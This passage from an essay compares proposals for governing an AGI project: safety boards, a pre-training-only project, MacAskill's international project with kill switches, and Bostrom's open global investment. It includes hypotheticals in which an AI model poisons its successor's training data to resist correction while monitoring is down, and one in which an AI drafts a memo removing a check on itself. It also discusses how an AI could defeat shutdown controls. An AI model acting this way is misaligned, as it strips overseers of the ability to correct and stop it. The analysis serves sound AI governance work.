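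The dissent panel would probably come from the audit team, which is part of the project. The board is closer to an independent check, though Hastings-Woodhouse also counts it among the project's leaders. It would be modeled on bodies such as the NRC, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. But in June 2025, Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, although the law lets a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A president could dismiss an AI board member just as quickly, and a court might take months to decide whether the dismissal was legal.

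The board's powers would also be limited to technical safety. It could block a dangerous training run, but it could not stop a president from using a safe model to win elections. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the design's scope.

### A project that only does pre-training

Another way to limit a single project is to give it less to do. Forethought suggests having it do only pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share with private companies models that are nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and sell access to them.

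Under the plan detailed in a comment on Forethought's research note, more than five companies would fine-tune the models, turn them into products and test each product's safety. By law, the project could do none of this, so it could not charge monopoly prices or spend huge profits on lobbying. Only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training, which would end the domestic race to build larger models.

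This would restore something like competition between developers. Engineers at several companies would work closely with each model, and each company would gain customers by noticing a fault that the others had missed. But all the companies would build on the same pre-trained model. If that model had a flaw that fine-tuning did not remove, every product in the country might share the flaw, and the companies would have no differently trained American model for comparison.

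A bigger gap in the plan is that the project would still train its most dangerous systems, AI agents that do AI research, while the companies would see models a step behind. The companies could therefore miss a problem that appeared first in the newest models. The project could also weaken the check without publicly breaking any contract, by delivering each new model a little later or with less access.

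A participant in the same discussion mentions an alternative from Yoshua Bengio, in which one coalition builds several AGIs on separate chip clusters and coordinates the training runs. The teams could then review each other's work, as the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories did with nuclear weapons, without having to race.

### MacAskill's international project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies own the project together. He calls this an "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. He supports the idea tentatively and expects many of his details to be wrong.

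The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later with less influence. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

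Voting power would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52%, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that respected the training limit, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but not vote.

The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this is deliberate, because giving allies real influence over only a few decisions makes the plan more acceptable to Washington and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Those decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to set on its goals, and when to deploy it and release its weights. Each decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree, and any four founders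 could block a decision.

MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the second condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only shares that carry votes. The United States would then have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. It could make every major decision alone, including changing the treaty. Restoring the founders' condition would prevent this.

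The plan also gives the allies physical control. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of these countries would have to agree to unlock the model. MacAskill included these measures in case the United States tried to seize the project after building AGI. They could also help against a misaligned AI, because a foreign government could shut it down even if American officials had come to depend on it. Forethought adds that if one member government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

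The original Intelsat offers some evidence that such arrangements can work. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States started with about 60% of the votes in 1964. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it needed support from some European members. If members disagreed after 60 days, the extra share needed for certain decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them for good.

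The United States had also promised to renegotiate, and new agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its vote at 40%. A dominant country kept its promise to give up control, but everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink, and satellites never gave it enough power to ignore its partners altogether. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce such a promise against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

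### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI in private hands, with one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government, probably the American one, could still block unsafe products or stop development until a company met its safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Because the state would not command it, this is not strictly a centralized project, and Bostrom offers it as an alternative to one. He leaves open whether there should be a single AGI company or several.

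If it included several companies, this model would keep nearly every check that exists today, including rival developers and staff who can change jobs. Companies could sue the government, as Anthropic did. Listing on a stock market would also subject them to disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, which Bostrom counts among the reasons AI companies have avoided listing.

A few people can control a company even when its ownership is widely spread. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class for founders and other key parties carries 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of all shares, in the special class, and the public held the other 99% as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely spread, but a company could follow his model loosely and leave a few people in control.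 Forethought's *AGI and World Government* objects that corporate governance was not designed to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or ignore it.

Bostrom worries more about the government seizing the company. Under one of his safeguards, several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which run only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed messages from four, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the centres.

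He also suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, so that the United States could not seize everything. That would make the company safer from its government, but it could make a misaligned AI harder to stop. Washington might not be able to enforce an order like the one that shut off Anthropic's models at a foreign data centre if the host government wanted to keep it running.

### An engineer finds signs of a hidden goal

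Suppose an AI model is helping to train its successor. An engineer notices that whenever the monitoring software is down, the model adds examples to the training data that would teach the successor to resist correction. The engineer cannot tell whether this comes from a hidden goal or is a strange side effect of training.

In an American project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features, events might go like this:

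1. The engineer asks the contact person to halt the successor's training, and the run stops within minutes.
2. Within an hour, the engineer sends written reasons to the audit and risk teams.
3. They find the warning credible, and a few hours later it reaches the board and a senior official in the executive branch.
4. The engineer's managers think the cause is a harmless bug. The engineer takes the dispute to a three-person panel, loses and appeals.
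5. The managers present a safety case for restarting. If the board has five members and needs four votes, two doubters are enough to keep the run stopped.

The warning travels quickly, and the engineer can start the process without anyone's agreement. But the engineer probably loses anonymity at the first step, because colleagues will know who stopped the run. Stopping the run also leaves the older model, the one that has behaved suspiciously, in operation. The board would have to withdraw that model's permissions separately, and the auditors might be using it to search the logs. If the president then replaced the two doubters, the engineer could go to Congress or an inspector general but could not legally tell a newspaper.

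MacAskill's international project would handle the same discovery differently:

1. The engineer works for an American company that the project has hired, and tells a manager. MacAskill's proposal does not include a right for staff to halt a run.
2. The company worries about losing its contract, but it informs the project's governors, who represent the countries that have invested more than 1% of the money.
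3. Continuing to train a model is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States uses its 52% to carry on.
4. Deploying the successor is on the list, and four founders refuse to allow it.
5. The Dutch government decides that even the training is too dangerous and uses a kill switch.

No American president can dismiss the people who act in the last two steps. But they can act only because the company passed on the warning. Without that warning, the Dutch government would have had no reason to use its kill switch.

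The two designs would work better together. Staff of an international project could have the right to halt a run, and the dissent panel could include experts from several founding countries. More foreigners would then see the project's secrets, and MacAskill lists weaker security as a possible drawback of involving more countries. That drawback might still be worth accepting, because a kill switch does little good if the government holding it doesn't know what the project is doing.

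### Could a powerful project drop its own rules?

Forethought's main objection to any rule inside a single project is that it would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. The table gives a rough judgement of how easily someone could remove each design's checks.

| Design | Checks it restores | Who could remove them | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven safety features | Staff who can halt training, auditors, and a board that can block it | The president, by replacing board members and auditors | Days, though a court might object months later |
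| Pre-training only | Several companies that know the models well | The project, by holding back its newest models | By the next release |
| International project | Foreign governments with votes and kill switches | The United States, by seizing the data centres on its territory | Hours, if the kill switches fail; much longer to replace the foreign half |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, courts and, if there are several companies, rivals | The host government, through orders or nationalization | Days by order, months by a new law |

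Supporters of a centralized project could reply that some rules are much harder to withdraw than others. Congress could put the rules in a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. The president could still get around the statute by emptying the board if training may continue unless the board objects. But if training must stop unless a supermajority of the board approves, an empty board leaves the project with no legal way to continue until the president finds willing replacements whom the Senate will confirm. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints require this kind of approval, which makes them considerably stronger than an ordinary oversight committee.

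Foreign partners could also deter withdrawal by threatening to cut off supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the chip industry cannot currently replace, and Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. But that dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to build AGI. The threat would therefore weaken as the project went on, leaving the allies with the least leverage near the end, when they would need it most.

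Separate control of computing power would act faster, because a director could not easily ignore a data centre shutdown as they might ignore a rule. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses chips that would need a licence to keep running, as a way to verify international treaties. A separate American agency could use the same technology on its own government's project. The research organization RAND judged such chips possible but thought they might take several years to develop and deploy.

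These controls have two weaknesses. First, MacAskill's foreign kill switches and Bostrom's signed messages seem to need some outside connection, but Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the project's data centres off from outside networks for security, which rules out a remote shutdown device. Second, an AI might attack the controls. OpenAI's models have already broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so a switch that depends on software alone might not hold against a misaligned successor. A system that shuts down when messages stop arriving is safer than one that waits for a command, but it still fails if the AI can forge the messages.

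Competition depends on policy too, since a government willing to abandon a project's charter could also force private companies to merge. Even today's embedded evaluators work on terms that the companies set. Forethought is still right that a charter is the weaker protection, because a secret project could stop following a rule without anyone outside noticing, while forcing companies to merge takes a public fight with shareholders.

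The objection is most serious if the project's leaders want to seize power, because they would have a strong reason to remove the checks. Leaders who do not know that their AI is misaligned would usually want to find out. Even a rule they could cancel would help them, since they would have no motive to cancel it when the engineer stopped the run.

Their rules would be more likely to weaken gradually. Suppose the engineer's warning is the tenth that year, and the first nine were false alarms that each delayed the project by a week. The director asks for a review of the pause rules, and the AI system that drafts it recommends that only senior managers be able to stop a run. If the director can approve the change alone, a sensible-looking memo is enough for the system to remove a check on itself. If Congress or foreign governments must also consent, the system has to persuade people who could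 get advice from someone else's AI.
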